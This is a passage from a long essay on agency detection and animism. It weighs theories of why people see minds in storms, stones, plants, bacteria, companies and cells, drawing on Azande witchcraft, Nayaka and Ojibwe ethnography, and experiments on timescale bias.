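However, Barrett allows people to overrule the detector, and learning about air pressure gives them a better reason to do so. The decline of belief in storm gods is therefore compatible with both theories. Testing whether meteorologists still have a fleeting impression of someone's anger when they hear a thunderclap would tell the theories apart.

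Some of the evidence that Willard and Russell-Wilks cite seems to support a reflex. They say that children readily see purposes in nature, and that adults do too when distraction or illness stops them from overriding the tendency. One study they cite found this in patients with Alzheimer's disease. If people see more purpose when they have less attention to spare, seeing purpose must take little effort, and resisting it must take more. Willard and Russell-Wilks could reply that seeing a purpose is not the same as seeing a mind, since someone might think that rain exists to water plants without asking who arranged it. But they argue that seeing purposes leads people to see minds, so the first step may be automatic.

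Karma is hard for both theories to explain. It accounts for why good and bad things happen to people, but it is a force rather than somebody's decision, so a tendency to detect agents shouldn't produce it. A wish for explanation can produce it, but that wish alone doesn't explain why people turn to agents in particular. To explain that, the theory depends heavily on the claim that minds are the most familiar explanation available.

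### Three reasons to see a mind

To explain why people choose minds, Willard and Russell-Wilks draw on a theory of anthropomorphism by the psychologists Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo, in *On seeing human* (2007). It has three parts:

- Knowledge about people, including oneself, comes to mind easily and often seems to fit. The more readily it does, the more humanlike a thing will appear.
- People want to understand and influence what is around them. Psychologists call this effectance motivation. A mind makes a thing seem intelligible, and also suggests what to do about it, because minds can be persuaded.
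- People want company. Those who lack it may find a friend in a pet or a god.

Willard and Russell-Wilks think that the first two matter most for belief in spirits. The second explains why people would prefer an angry god, whom they can try to appease with a gift, to an impersonal cause they can do nothing about. A wish for explanation alone doesn't account for that preference.

Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues (2010), in *Making Sense by Making Sentient*, tested the second part in five studies. People anthropomorphised a nonhuman thing more when the researchers made it seem less predictable or gave them more incentive to master it. This is better evidence than a correlation, because the researchers manipulated the motive. But people who see moods in an unreliable computer are attributing a mind to something they already know is there, not detecting an agent. To believe in a storm god, people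 must also suppose that there is somebody behind the storm, and these studies don't show that unpredictability leads them to do that.

Willard and Russell-Wilks take an example closer to religion from the anthropologist Bronisław Malinowski, who found that islanders in the western Pacific performed more rituals before deep-sea fishing, where success depended largely on luck, than before other kinds of fishing. The comparison is useful because the same people, with the same beliefs, did both. But deep-sea fishing is presumably also more frightening, and Barrett expects fear to make people detect more agents. A ritual also doesn't have to be addressed to anyone. Foster and Kokko's models of superstition would predict rituals in uncertain conditions even in animals with no idea of a spirit.

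### Termites and witches

The best-known case of people explaining misfortune by an agent comes from the Azande of central Africa, among whom the British anthropologist E. E. Evans-Pritchard spent twenty months. *The Notion of Witchcraft explains Unfortunate Events*, a chapter of his 1937 book on them, describes the collapse of an old granary. A granary is a heavy structure of beams and clay on wooden supports. People sit under it in the heat of the day, and sometimes it falls on them.

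The Azande know that termites eat the granary's supports and that the people were sitting under it for the shade. They want to know why it fell while these particular people were there, and they answer that it was witchcraft. In their view, without witchcraft the granary would have fallen on nobody, or the people would have sat there unharmed. Evans-Pritchard remarks that Europeans have no explanation for this timing and see only two chains of causes that happened to meet.

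The Azande call witchcraft the "second spear", after the hunting custom that the second man to spear an animal shares the credit. If an elephant kills a man, the elephant is the first spear and witchcraft is the second. Witchcraft therefore doesn't replace the physical cause, and a better account of termites wouldn't displace the belief in witchcraft. Willard and Russell-Wilks think this is why germ theory hasn't ended religious explanations of illness. Germ theory explains how people catch a disease but not why one woman caught it this winter and her sister didn't.

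The Azande don't blame witches for everything. A potter whose pot cracks in the kiln may suspect witchcraft, but if someone finds a pebble in the clay, people blame the pebble. They attribute a failure to witchcraft only when competent people have taken the usual care. A thief or an adulterer also can't plead that he was bewitched. This may be part of why so few societies in Jackson's study had supernatural explanations of theft. The culprit is often known, but people's unwillingness to give him an excuse may matter just as much.

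One Zande practice goes against the idea that people look for a hidden agent only when there is no visible one. If a member of the tribe murders another with a spear, the Azande put him to death and don't look for a witch. If the killer is from another tribe, the victim's relatives or prince will try to find the witch responsible, even if everybody knows who held the spear. This is probably because the foreigner is out of reach. In an earlier article, *Witchcraft* (1935), Evans-Pritchard argued that the Azande pick out witchcraft from the other causes because it is the only one they can do something about. They can ask a neighbour to stop, which they can't do with a buffalo or a granary. This explanation is very close to effectance motivation and has little to do with detection.

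The Azande need no sign of an agent. Evans-Pritchard writes that when somebody dies, they already know witchcraft was the cause and only have to find the witch. They do this by putting names to an oracle, choosing people who were on bad terms with the victim. But each Zande learned all this as a child. The granary example therefore shows how people use agents to explain chance events, but not how anybody first came to do so, which is what Willard and Russell-Wilks's theory of origins needs evidence for.

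### An error, or a hypothesis?

Someone who blames a witch for a granary's collapse has seen the collapse accurately and drawn a conclusion from it. Any mistake is therefore in their reasoning, whereas someone who takes a boulder for a bear has made a mistake of perception. Whether the conclusion about the witch was reasonable depends on what else they had grounds to believe.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that people sit under a granary for four hours a day and that termites are equally likely to bring it down at any hour. One in six of the collapses that happen by chance will then hit someone, whereas a witch who wanted to hurt people would make sure they were there. By Bayes's rule, a collapse that hits someone therefore makes the odds that a witch timed it six times higher. Someone who thought beforehand that witches time one collapse in 1,000 should put the chance at 0.6%, and someone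 who thought they time half of all collapses should put it at 86%. Both have reasoned correctly from the same event, and they disagree because they started with different beliefs.

So it matters whether people can correct the earlier belief. In this example, a list of 100 collapses would be enough to settle the question, because 58% should hit somebody if witches time half of all collapses, and 17% if they time none. But the list must include granaries that fell on nobody, which people have least reason to talk about. To a person who remembers only the accidents, every collapse will seem to have hit someone.

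The Azande checked their conclusions, but in a way that could hardly contradict them. In 1935 Evans-Pritchard described how a family would make magic to avenge a death. When somebody else in the neighbourhood eventually died, the oracle confirmed that the magic had worked, and that person's family then made magic of their own. If an oracle gave a wrong answer, the Azande concluded that someone had broken a taboo before consulting it. Evans-Pritchard thought it useless to argue with people about beliefs that were, in his words, "perfectly coherent".

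The belief also had some truth in it. Evans-Pritchard separated witchcraft, a power that nobody has, from sorcery, the attempt to harm others by magic. Sorcery can't kill anybody, but Evans-Pritchard had no doubt that people often attempted it. A Zande who suspected that a neighbour wished him dead could therefore be right, even though the wish had not brought down the granary.

False explanations can still make useful predictions. Willard and Russell-Wilks imagine a people who think that a spirit strikes down those who keep dirty houses. They clean their houses and fall ill less often, which they take as evidence of the spirit. Their belief predicts illness better than no theory at all, and by the standard of the intentional stance they would be right to hold it until someone offered a better theory. An accurate learner might well begin with the spirit too. But if a clean household later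 fell ill after drinking from a contaminated well, the accurate learner would suspect the water instead of inventing a new offence against the spirit.

Weather is the easier case for such a learner, because a mechanism forecasts rain better than a god's temper does. Misfortune is harder, because nothing forecasts which people will be under a granary when it collapses, and the answer "no reason" gives them nothing to do. This explanation assumes that talk of spirits is meant to explain events. Many anthropologists doubt that, at least for peoples who treat a river or a bear as a person, and think such talk is mainly a way of living with rivers and bears.

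## Is animism a mistake about what is an agent?

The English anthropologist Edward Burnett Tylor made animism a subject of study in *Primitive Culture* (1871). He defined it as belief in spiritual beings, and he thought it was a mistake. In his account, early people dreamed of dead relatives, and of being far away while their bodies slept, and concluded that everybody has a "ghost-soul" that can leave the body and survive it. They then supposed, as a child might, that animals, plants and stones had souls too.

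The anthropologist Nurit Bird-David (1999), in *"Animism" Revisited*, rejects Tylor's theory. Tylor knew the peoples he wrote about only from other writers' reports, but he had spent a month investigating the séances of spiritualists in Victorian London. He thought spiritualism was a survival of "savage thought". Bird-David thinks he instead based his idea of savage thought on the séances.

Even if Tylor was right, his theory doesn't make animism a case of hyperactive agency detection. His dreamers draw two bad conclusions, but they don't mistake the sound of the wind for a creature.

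Guthrie attributes the mistake to perception instead of reasoning. He treats belief in spirits as part of a wider habit of seeing life in lifeless things, which he explains by arguing that people bet on the most significant possibility. In his account, an animistic interpretation "aims too high" because it credits a thing with more organisation than it has.

Bird-David objects that if people animated things because they were unsure what those things were, they should do it least with things they know well. Yet people talk to the plants they grow and the cars they love. Researchers who study animal behaviour learn to treat their animals as objects, but the more they interact with the animals, the more they regard them as persons. She also asks why a whole people would keep such a mistake, when Guthrie says that people discover these errors afterwards. A hiker who mistakes a boulder for a bear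 doesn't go on honouring the boulder.

A defender of Guthrie can answer the point about cars by noting that the owner of a car knows that it is a car but may not know whether it will start. Waytz and colleagues found that people attribute more of a mind to things that behave unpredictably. It is harder to explain why people keep their mistakes. Atran and Boyer also asked why mistaking a noise at night for an agent should ever lead to a lasting belief.

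In the 1960s, the French anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss argued that people use the differences between natural species to think about the divisions between their own groups. On this view, a clan that claims kinship with bears is talking about how it differs from the clan next door, so it can't be wrong about bears. Bird-David objects that this explains animism away. Philippe Descola, who later contrasted "totemic" systems with "animic" ones, still called animism one of the oldest puzzles in anthropology.

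### "No! But some are"

The American anthropologist Irving Hallowell (1960), in *Ojibwa Ontology, Behavior, and World View*, took what people told him more literally. In the 1930s he had worked with Ojibwe people near Lake Winnipeg in Canada. Their language puts stones in the grammatical class of living things, so he asked an old man whether all the stones around them were alive. The man thought for a long while and replied, "No! But some are."

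Grammar alone can't have decided the old man's answer. French speakers call a table "she" without thinking it female, and if he had simply been following his language, he would have said that every stone was alive. In the stories Hallowell collected, the living stones were the ones that had moved or opened a mouth towards somebody. The old man seems to have understood Hallowell's question, although an article in the New Statesman concludes that it was the wrong one because whether all rocks are alive isn't the issue for animists. He sorted stones into two groups, and he presumably had reasons for where he put them.

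Hallowell also noticed that the Ojibwe idea of a person is hard to translate. In English, a person is a human being, but the Ojibwe category was wider and included human persons, animal persons and wind persons. Someone who called a stone a person was not calling it human, and Hallowell coined the phrase "other-than-human persons" to make this clear.

Bird-David took up his idea with the Nayaka of South India, who hunted and gathered in a forested valley and numbered fewer than 70 when she lived with them in 1978 and 1979. They spoke of *devaru*. Other ethnographers translate similar words as "spirits" or "supernatural beings", but she prefers "superpersons". A woman called Devi showed her a stone and said that while she was digging for roots, "this devaru came towards her". She said another stone had jumped onto a woman's lap as she rested under a tree. The women had brought both stones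 home to live with them. The Nayaka regarded the many other stones in the area as ordinary stones.

Nayaka made the same distinction among elephants. One man saw an elephant walk harmlessly between the huts at night, and said this was how he knew it was a devaru. Another met one that looked straight into his eyes. A third, out gathering with Bird-David, heard a lone elephant he judged dangerous, went another way, and called it simply an elephant.

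All three men knew that an elephant was there, and nobody doubts that elephants are agents. So in these cases "devaru" can't mean that someone has detected an agent. According to Bird-David, it describes what happened between the elephant and the man. Nayaka think of a person as someone they share with, and anything can become a person if it responds to them and they respond to it.

This reverses the order of events in Barrett's theory, where people detect an agent, attribute a mind to it and may then try to befriend it. Bird-David thinks people socialise with things first and come to see them as persons as a result. She suggests that human intelligence evolved largely for dealing with other people, so people use their social skills on anything whose behaviour they can't fully predict or control.

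Every year or so, each Nayaka village held a gathering of two days and a night at which men went into trances and spoke as devaru. People joked with the devaru, haggled, complained of neglect and asked for cures. When the conversation flagged, the devaru grumbled, and somebody would reluctantly come over to talk to them. Bird-David sometimes listened to them by herself so that others could get on with their chores. She argues that these gatherings train people to notice how animals and stones respond to them at other times. Andersen similarly claims that ritual teaches people where to expect agents, but he uses this to explain false detections.

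The stones do look like false detections. A stone that moves towards somebody without a visible push shows one of the cues Heider and Simmel identified in their film, and loose stones roll when someone digs near them. Barrett's detector could pick out such a stone from hundreds of others. But it can't explain why a woman would carry the stone home and invite it to parties for years, and Bird-David's account is much better at explaining this.

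### What her critics said

In one of the comments published with Bird-David's paper, the anthropologist Alan Sandstrom objected that she had too few stories, treated Nayaka as though they all thought alike, and never explained how anyone becomes an animist. He also asked whether she would give creationism the same standing as science. She replied that she wasn't attacking science, but that she saw it as one of several ways of knowing and not the best one for every purpose.

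This doesn't settle what to do when two ways of knowing give different answers. An elephant once trampled two Nayaka huts while their owners were away. Months later, at a gathering, a man called Atti-Mathen asked the devaru whether they had been involved. They said they had done it, because Nayaka had departed from custom. Someone who studies elephants might say the animal was looking for food. Both accounts could be partly right, but if the elephant would have come regardless of how Nayaka behaved, the devaru's explanation was wrong.

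Eduardo Viveiros de Castro thought that the same story counted against her theory, because this devaru was punishing people, not sharing with them. He also argued that she had turned animism, a view about what exists, into a view about how people know things. Tim Ingold was more sympathetic. He thought the mistake was made by theorists who assume that the world comes already divided into the animate and the inanimate.

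### A different idea of an agent?

Tylor and Guthrie both assume that animists have the same idea of an agent as everyone else and apply it too widely. *Grounding principles for inferring agency* (ojalehto, Medin and García, 2017) compares this assumption with the possibility that some peoples understand agency through communication and relationships instead of minds. Its two experiments compared Indigenous Ngöbe adults in Panama with American college students. They adapted measures from research on how people perceive minds, and asked about plants, non-living natural things and complex artefacts.

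In *Agency concepts across cultures*, an earlier conference paper on the same two groups, people ranked various things by their capacity for agency and explained their rankings. Ngöbe participants were more likely to attribute agency to nonhuman natural things. Participants' explanations also suggested that the two groups used different theories, one about psychology and the other about communication.

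Suppose two people watch a vine reach a pole and coil round it. One says the vine is not an agent, because it has no thoughts, and the other says it is one, because it responds to what it touches. They agree about everything the vine does but disagree about what counts as an agent, and neither has raised a false alarm.

The experiments can't show which group is more accurate, because there was no correct ranking to compare the answers with. A ranking shows only that a person thinks a tree has more agency than a rock, not how much agency they think either has. Ngöbe adults also differ from American students in age, schooling and probably the amount of time they spend among plants, so the results may partly reflect experience rather than culture.

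In other studies, Ngöbe and American participants looked through a wordless non-fiction picture book about a coyote and a badger hunting. Most Ngöbe thought the animals were cooperating, while most Americans thought they were competing. Coyotes do hunt alongside badgers in the wild, and can catch more that way. So the Ngöbe participants' readiness to see social relations among animals didn't make them less accurate here, and may have made them more accurate.

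In *Cognition Beyond the Human*, the psychologists ojalehto mays, Seligman and Medin (2020) have since applied such experiments to the anthropological debate over the "new animism", the name for accounts like Bird-David's. Graham Harvey, a scholar of religion, describes the subject of these accounts as people who find the world to be a community of persons, not all of them human, and treat it as one.

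### How old is animism?

Tylor thought that animism was the earliest form of religion. In *Hunter-Gatherers and the Origins of Religion*, Peoples, Duda and Marlowe (2016) tested this on 33 hunter-gatherer societies from around the world. They built a family tree of these societies from 301 published trees based on genes and languages. Then they calculated which beliefs the societies' last common ancestors probably held, as a biologist might infer that the ancestor of all mammals had hair.

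| Belief or practice | Societies that have it | Likelihood that the common ancestors had it |
|---|---|---|
| Animism | 100% | 0.99 |
| Afterlife | 79% | 0.50 |
| Shamans | 79% | 0.56 |
| Ancestor worship | 45% | 0.50 |
| A creator god active in human affairs | 15% | 0.05 |

The deepest split in the tree is between hunter-gatherers in sub-Saharan Africa and those elsewhere. If the result is right, animism is older than the main migration out of Africa, which took place more than 60,000 years ago.

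The figure of 0.99 adds little to the 100% beside it, because a method that assumes societies inherit their traits will almost inevitably assign a trait to the ancestor when every living society has it. The method gave no clear answer about whether the ancestor believed in an afterlife, a belief found in four out of five societies. Peoples and colleagues concede that one could infer that animism came first simply because it is universal.

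Their own explanation is that animism is a by-product of the ability to understand other minds. If so, each people could have arrived at it independently rather than inheriting it, and the table would look the same. Animism would probably still be very old, because the ability is, but the family tree would no longer be the evidence for its age.

The researchers define animism as the belief that all natural things, even thunder, have intentions or a vital force and can influence people's lives. Taken strictly, this excludes the old man who thought that only some stones were alive, and the Nayaka. Coders who count such peoples as animists must be using the definition more loosely, so the code "present" covers very different beliefs. The researchers also relied on ethnographers' judgements, and an ethnographer who had read Tylor had reason to look for animism.

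The living societies are also an imperfect guide to ancient ones, as Peoples and colleagues acknowledge. These societies have histories as long as everyone else's, and one of the 33, the Sandawe of East Africa, now mainly herd and farm. Religious traits also fit the family tree poorly, which suggests that societies often gained and lost them.

Being old and universal doesn't make a belief true or false. For most of history, people everywhere thought the sun went round the earth.

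### Three ways to call a river a person

Someone who calls a river a person may be predicting what it will do, stating a rule for how to treat it, or claiming that it has an inner life. Whether an accurate observer could prove them wrong depends on which of these they mean.

Suppose the people of a village make an offering before they ford a river, and predict that the river will drown those who don't. Over many years, 29 people drown in 10,000 crossings with an offering, and 143 drown in 10,000 crossings without one. The villagers then have impressive evidence that crossing without an offering offends the river.

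But suppose that people skip the offering when they are in a hurry, and that they hurry when the water is rising. The observer also records the depth:

| Crossings | Low water | Drowned | High water | Drowned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With an offering | 9,000 | 9 | 1,000 | 20 |
| Without an offering | 3,000 | 3 | 7,000 | 140 |

With or without an offering, one crossing in 1,000 ends in a drowning at low water, and 20 in 1,000 do at high water. The offering makes no difference, so the prediction is false. The villagers might still do well to keep the custom, because it makes people stop on the bank, where they get a good look at the water.

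The observer can also ask whether the river pursues any goal. When a river is dammed, it rises until it flows over or around the dam. Both a goal of reaching the sea and the fact that water runs downhill would explain this, but the second better explains why the Jordan ends in the Dead Sea, more than 400 metres below the level of the ocean. A salmon, by contrast, will leap up a waterfall to reach the place where it spawns.

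The villagers may instead mean that people should not foul the river and should ask before taking its fish. *Yang, forest animism, and environmental perception among the Bahnar*, a study of a people in Vietnam, describes similar customs among the Daur Mongols, who sprinkle milk for local spirits and avoid polluting water. Measurements can't show that such rules are false, just as they can't refute a rule that guests eat first. New Zealand's parliament made the Whanganui River a legal person in 2017, and the fact that the river is water doesn't make that law a mistake. Much of what Bird-David describes is similar. Nayaka counted as kin anyone who kept sharing with them, including her, so a lack of genetic relatedness would not have shown that they were wrong.

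An observer can still test the reasons people give for a rule. People who say that fouling the water makes children ill may well be right. But if they say that the river sends the illness in revenge, they are again predicting what the river will do, and the observer can check whether illness follows only when someone meant to offend.

The villagers may also mean that the river feels something when people foul it. Sentience is central to the definition in Swancutt's *Animism* (2019), which covers people who attribute it to animals, plants, cars or robots. An accurate observer has grounds to doubt that a river feels anything. People credit other people and animals with feelings because of their behaviour and their bodies, but a river has no nervous system, and gravity and the shape of its bed can explain everything it does.

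That makes it improbable that a river has feelings, but records like those of the drownings could never settle the question. If the feelings changed what the river did, an observer could look for the change. But an observer who put the chance of feelings with no effects at one in a million could never check whether such estimates were calibrated, because nobody ever finds out whether a river was hurt.

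Animists needn't choose between these meanings and may use all of them in a single conversation. Nayaka who tease a devaru about its appetite are maintaining a relationship, which is neither true nor false. When they ask it to cure a fever, they expect the fever to go down, and that expectation can be wrong.

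## Which agents do people overlook?

Someone who thinks a river is taking revenge sees an agent that probably isn't there. Writers on HADD say much less about the opposite mistake, which is missing an agent that is there. The theory implies that if people detect agents on slight evidence of every kind, they should seldom miss one. Yet for most of history nobody knew that bacteria existed, and few people who watch a vine climb a pole think it has a goal.

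### Sunflowers and wolves

Speed affects how much of a mind people see in something. Morewedge, Preston and Wegner (2007), in *Timescale Bias in the Attribution of Mind*, asked 240 people, most of them students, to rate people, animals, plants and a rock by marking lines 115 millimetres long. One line ran from not moving at all to moving faster than the eye can see, and the other from not appearing to have a mind to definitely appearing to have one. These are some of the average marks, in millimetres:

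| | Speed | Mind |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 68 | 108 |
| Venus flytrap | 40 | 32 |
| Vine | 20 | 18 |
| Sunflower | 23 | 11 |
| Rock | 13 | 6 |

People saw less mind in a thing the more its speed differed from a human's, whether it was faster or slower. This also held among animals alone, where a curve that rose and then fell with speed explained 37% of the variation in how much mind people saw. A straight line explained only 6%, and brain weight almost nothing. The flytrap scored three times as high for mind as the sunflower. Neither has a brain, and both respond to their surroundings, but only the flytrap moves fast enough for people to see.

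These ratings could reflect what people already believed about wolves and sloths, so the researchers also varied speed directly. They showed 63 students films of robots, animated shapes and plastic action figures, slowed down, sped up or at roughly human walking pace. Students saw the most intention, thought, intelligence and consciousness at walking pace. Another 94 students watched a cartoon of a blob oozing down a street. The blob's speed stayed the same, but the people behind it moved at that speed, a third of it or 3.3 times it. Students credited the blob with the most mind when it moved at the same speed as the people. That result is statistically borderline (p is about 0.05), but it suggests that people compare a thing's speed with that of the humans around it.

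Morewedge and colleagues call this *timescale bias*. They suggest the bias is useful because there is little point in guessing the thoughts of something too fast to escape or too slow to be a threat. I doubt the first half, since a person who can't outrun a lion has good reason to wonder whether it has seen her.

Everyone who watched the blob noticed it, so these studies measured mind attribution rather than agency detection. Slowness can prevent detection only when a thing moves so slowly that people don't see it move.

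### Six hours of a pea plant

The growing tip of a climbing bean moves in circles, too slowly for people to see. Each turn takes two or three hours, according to an article in EuropeNow. Charles Darwin and his son Francis found such movements in many plants and called them *circumnutation*. According to *Autonomously shaping natural climbing plants*, the tip swings round because cells on different sides of the stem gain and lose water, which makes the sides grow unequally.

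Time-lapse film makes plant movement visible. For *Plant awareness in the hand* (2024), Guerra, Betti and colleagues photographed a pea plant every three minutes for about six hours as it approached and grasped a pole. They played the pictures back in 4.5 seconds, nearly 5,000 times faster, so that the plant moved at about the speed of a hand. Thirty-two people watched this and other films while the researchers stimulated the part of the brain that controls the hand and measured how strongly a hand muscle twitched. The twitch usually grows when people watch somebody move, but not when they watch moving objects or a waterfall. It also grew when the participants watched the pea plant move, but not when the plant was still.

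So at the right speed, a plant affects observers somewhat like an animal does. But the twitch also grew when the plant circled without grasping anything, so the experiment doesn't show that people saw the plant as having a goal.

People also overlook plants in the simpler sense of not noticing them, and they would do so whether or not plants are agents. Guerra and colleagues review evidence that animals hold attention longer than plants do, and that even botany students remember pictures of animals better than pictures of plants.

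Whether climbing plants are agents is harder to settle. Researchers agree that they respond to supports and benefit from them. Gianoli (2015) reports in *The behavioural ecology of climbing plants* that plants with a support grow larger and reproduce more than those left on the ground. In *Ascent and Attachment in Pea Plants*, plants near a support bent towards it and arranged their tendrils to grasp it, while plants without one eventually stopped circling and collapsed.

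Whether plants act intentionally is disputed. *Can Plants Move Like Animals?* reports that pea tendrils approach and grasp a pole with movements comparable to an animal's reach, and suggests that plants may be able to act intentionally. The resemblance is weak evidence for that. A square on a screen can replay a hunter's movements exactly without having a goal. A stem that sweeps in circles will often hit a nearby pole by chance, and if its tendrils curl around whatever they touch, the plant will climb without aiming at anything.

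Bending towards the pole before touching it is better evidence, because the plant must then be responding to where the pole is. An experimenter could move the pole halfway through the approach and see whether the plant changes course, and formal versions of this test exist. A plant that kept correcting its course would be an agent in the same minimal sense as a live program steering a square.

When researchers filmed 20 French bean plants, some of them with a garden cane 30 centimetres away, Science Focus asked whether the beans might be "consciously controlling their growth". Film of a plant's movements can't show whether the plant has a mind. *On the prospects of basal cognition research becoming fully evolutionary* describes a related doubt about claims that organisms without neurons learn and remember. Sceptics argue that nobody has shown that this "learning" resembles what cognitive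 scientists study in animals.

People also differ in how readily they overlook plants. ojalehto and colleagues found that Ngöbe adults in Panama attributed more agency to nonhuman natural things than American students did. The timescale studies tested mainly American students, who may be unusually bad at noticing what plants do.

### Too small to see

Antonie van Leeuwenhoek saw bacteria through a lens in the 1670s, but most physicians did not accept that they cause diseases until the late nineteenth century. Before then, people who caught cholera or plague were in close contact with billions of living things without knowing it.

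Bacteria could reasonably count as agents, since many swim towards food and away from poisons, changing direction as the concentration changes. Scientists still know too little about microbes' senses and behaviour to predict what they will do in unfamiliar surroundings, according to *Life, its origin, and its distribution*.

People overlooked bacteria because they could not perceive them, not because they demanded too much evidence. Without a microscope, a person cannot see or hear any difference between water full of cholera and clean water, so their sensitivity, d′, is zero. Lowering their threshold would only make them say "agent" more often about both kinds of water.

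Supernatural explanations of disease, which Jackson and his colleagues found in 96% of the societies they studied, are hard to count as either hits or misses. If a family blames a spirit for a child's fever and the cause is a bacterium, they have reported an agent that is not there and missed one that is. Many European physicians blamed bad air for epidemics, so they also missed the agent but avoided the false alarm. The family was arguably closer to the truth, since something alive had entered the child. But an offering to the spirit would not have helped, while a physician who drained a swamp because of its smell might have got rid of some mosquitoes.

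### Three members and a factory

A company has no body to see or hear, yet people routinely say that a company wants to enter a market or that France is annoyed. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that some groups really are agents, and that nobody can explain what they do by treating them as collections of individuals.

Their argument starts from a problem with majority voting. Suppose that a firm's board will build a factory only if demand is growing and the firm can afford it. The three members think as follows:

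| Member | Is demand growing? | Can the firm afford it? | Build? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Cleo | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority accepts both reasons for building but rejects the conclusion, even though each member's views are consistent. Pettit (2003), in *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, calls this the *discursive dilemma* and argues that any group that claims to have purposes will run into it. Such a group has to keep its collective views consistent, even if that means departing from what most of its members think.

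The board could vote only on the two reasons and accept whatever follows. It would then build the factory, although two of its three members are against it. Another board with exactly the same opinions could vote directly on the factory and not build it. So what the group thinks depends on its procedure as well as its members' opinions. List and Pettit conclude that we have to treat the group as an agent in its own right.

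A main objection is that members can exploit the procedure. If the board votes only on the reasons, Ben can stop the factory by claiming that demand isn't growing. The board then votes two to one that demand isn't growing, although two of its members believe it is. An observer who treats the board as an agent weighing evidence would wrongly expect it to accept that demand is growing, while one who knows what Ben wants would predict the vote correctly. List and Pettit count something as an agent if treating it as one explains and predicts its behaviour better, so by their standard such a board may not count as an agent.

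I think this objection works for people who know how a company's directors make decisions. A passenger who expects an airline to match a rival's fares doesn't know how its directors vote, and can sensibly assume that the airline wants customers. Whether this assumption is a mistake depends on what else the observer knows, as with Dennett's intentional stance.

Ordinary speakers already treat firms and countries as agents, so if List and Pettit are right that groups can be agents, the people who overlook group agents are mainly theorists who insist that only individuals act. If their critics are right, ordinary speakers see too many agents.

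Insect colonies pose a different problem, that of finding the agent's boundary. Bourrat and Barron (2026) point out in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization* that biologists used to think worker bees serve the queen, when in fact the workers collectively control her. People who watched a hive saw that something in it was pursuing a goal, but they thought a single bee was in control.

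### Goals inside the body

The biologist Michael Levin makes the broadest claim that people overlook agents. In *Bioelectric networks* (2023), he argues that people are good at recognising intelligence in medium-sized things that move at medium speeds, because their sense organs face outward. He suggests that if people had something like a tongue in their bloodstream, they would immediately see how cleverly the liver and kidneys keep them alive. In *Competency in Navigating Arbitrary Spaces* (2022), Fields and Levin conclude that people are "intrinsically bad at recognizing intelligence in unfamiliar guises".

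Levin, following the psychologist William James, defines intelligence as the ability to reach the same goal by different means. Levin and Resnik (2026), in *Mind Everywhere*, give examples of cells that seem to have it. Newt cells with extra copies of their DNA can be far larger than normal, yet they still build a body of the right size and shape, using different molecular mechanisms if necessary. Flatworms placed in barium, which they are unlikely to have encountered before, lose their heads. They then increase the activity of just a handful of genes and grow new heads that tolerate it.

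Levin and Resnik want experimenters to look for intelligence by disturbing a system to see whether it still reaches the same result, and by asking which description gives them the most control over it, rather than inferring intelligence from complexity. On their definition, a thermostat is an agent and a piece of granite isn't. In one experiment, a 24-hour stimulus was enough to make an animal's leg regrow over a year and a half. They take this as a sign that the cells already have the leg as a goal and only need prompting, since nobody had to direct each cell.

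Critics reply that Levin stretches words like "goal" and "intelligence" until they no longer pick out anything special. Levin and Resnik answer that brains are made of chemistry too, and that scientists should revise their categories as they make discoveries. Their answer defends the wider use of these words, but it doesn't show that a flatworm's cells have goals in the sense a worried reader might have in mind.

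Bourrat and Barron reply more precisely by separating two questions that Levin tends to combine: whether something could have a goal, and whether it is useful to describe it as having one. It is useful to say that the heart is for pumping blood, but this doesn't make the heart an agent. To answer the first question, they imagine moving something to a random place in its normal environment. If it can keep itself going and reproduce for a time, it is a candidate for having goals.

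Many cells pass this test, as do most plants and animals and many insect colonies. Beekeepers regularly move whole hives, which thrive after the move. A human gene fails because it can't be copied outside its place in the genome, and tissues and organs mostly fail because they need a blood supply. A skin graft dies unless surgeons attach it where blood vessels can feed it. Bourrat and Barron think that people who credit a liver with goals are mistakenly giving it the goals of the whole body. They accept Levin's warning against an irrational fear of talking about goals, but they also caution against "teleophilia", the habit of finding goals everywhere.

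Bourrat and Barron's test measures self-sufficiency more than goals. A person on dialysis must be connected to a machine to stay alive, much as a graft must be connected to a blood supply, but still has goals. They present the test only as a rough guide, and it is a good way to ask where an agent's boundary lies.

Levin's standard makes it difficult to say what people are missing. Levin and Resnik describe the detection of agency as "fallible, observer-dependent (not objective), and empirical". If a group of cells is an agent because a biologist can control it better by treating it as one, then someone who doesn't want to control the cells isn't wrong about them when they fail to see an agent. Doctors may still be missing useful treatments, which is the claim that matters most to Levin.

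Bongard and Levin (2023), in *There's Plenty of Room Right Here*, add that overestimating agency is no worse than underestimating it, because both make people deal less effectively with the world. This contradicts Guthrie's example of the hiker, who is much better off mistaking a boulder for a bear than the reverse. Neither claim can be true in general. A biologist who overestimates what cells can do may waste years on a failed experiment, while one who underestimates them may never think of one that would have worked.

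### When people see less mind in other people

People also underestimate the minds of agents they have detected. In the remaining timescale study, 49 students watched films of a person walking down a busy street at about half the normal speed, at normal speed (1.35 metres a second) or at one and a half times normal speed. They then rated how competent, intelligent and smart the person seemed, and how much the person seemed to have a mind. Walkers at normal speed got the highest ratings, even in the first film each student saw, when the student had no other walker for comparison.

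Seeing less mind in other people is a mild relative of *dehumanisation*, which means denying people qualities that others regard as human. People who do this have still detected the agent. A guard who thinks that prisoners feel little still knows they are there. Likewise, the students knew the walker was there, because the researchers had pointed the walker out in a still picture beforehand. Schroeder describes two judgements, whether an agent has a mind and how strong its mental capacities are, and the students' mistake, if they made one, concerned the second. Morewedge and colleagues cite research that found a similar error between groups, with people attributing more complex emotions to members of their own group than to outsiders.

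The study of walkers may not show even that much. In *Timescale Halo*, Hernandez, Preston and Hepler (2014) showed the same films to 51 students and asked about bad mental traits as well as good ones. Students rated walkers at normal speed higher than slow or fast ones on average across the good traits, such as being rational or warm, but lower on average across the three bad traits (being deceptive, irritable and able to feel pain), although these need a mind too. Ratings of how conscious the walkers seemed barely changed, at 5.16 out of 7 for slow walkers, 5.24 for normal ones and 5.22 for fast ones. So the students probably liked people who walked at a normal speed and thought better of their minds, without thinking that slow or fast walkers had less of a mind.

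Hernandez and colleagues tested only human walkers, so their result doesn't explain why people see little mind in a sunflower. Liking could still affect how much mind people see in nonhumans, since people may be fonder of dogs than of houseflies.

### What a lower threshold can't find

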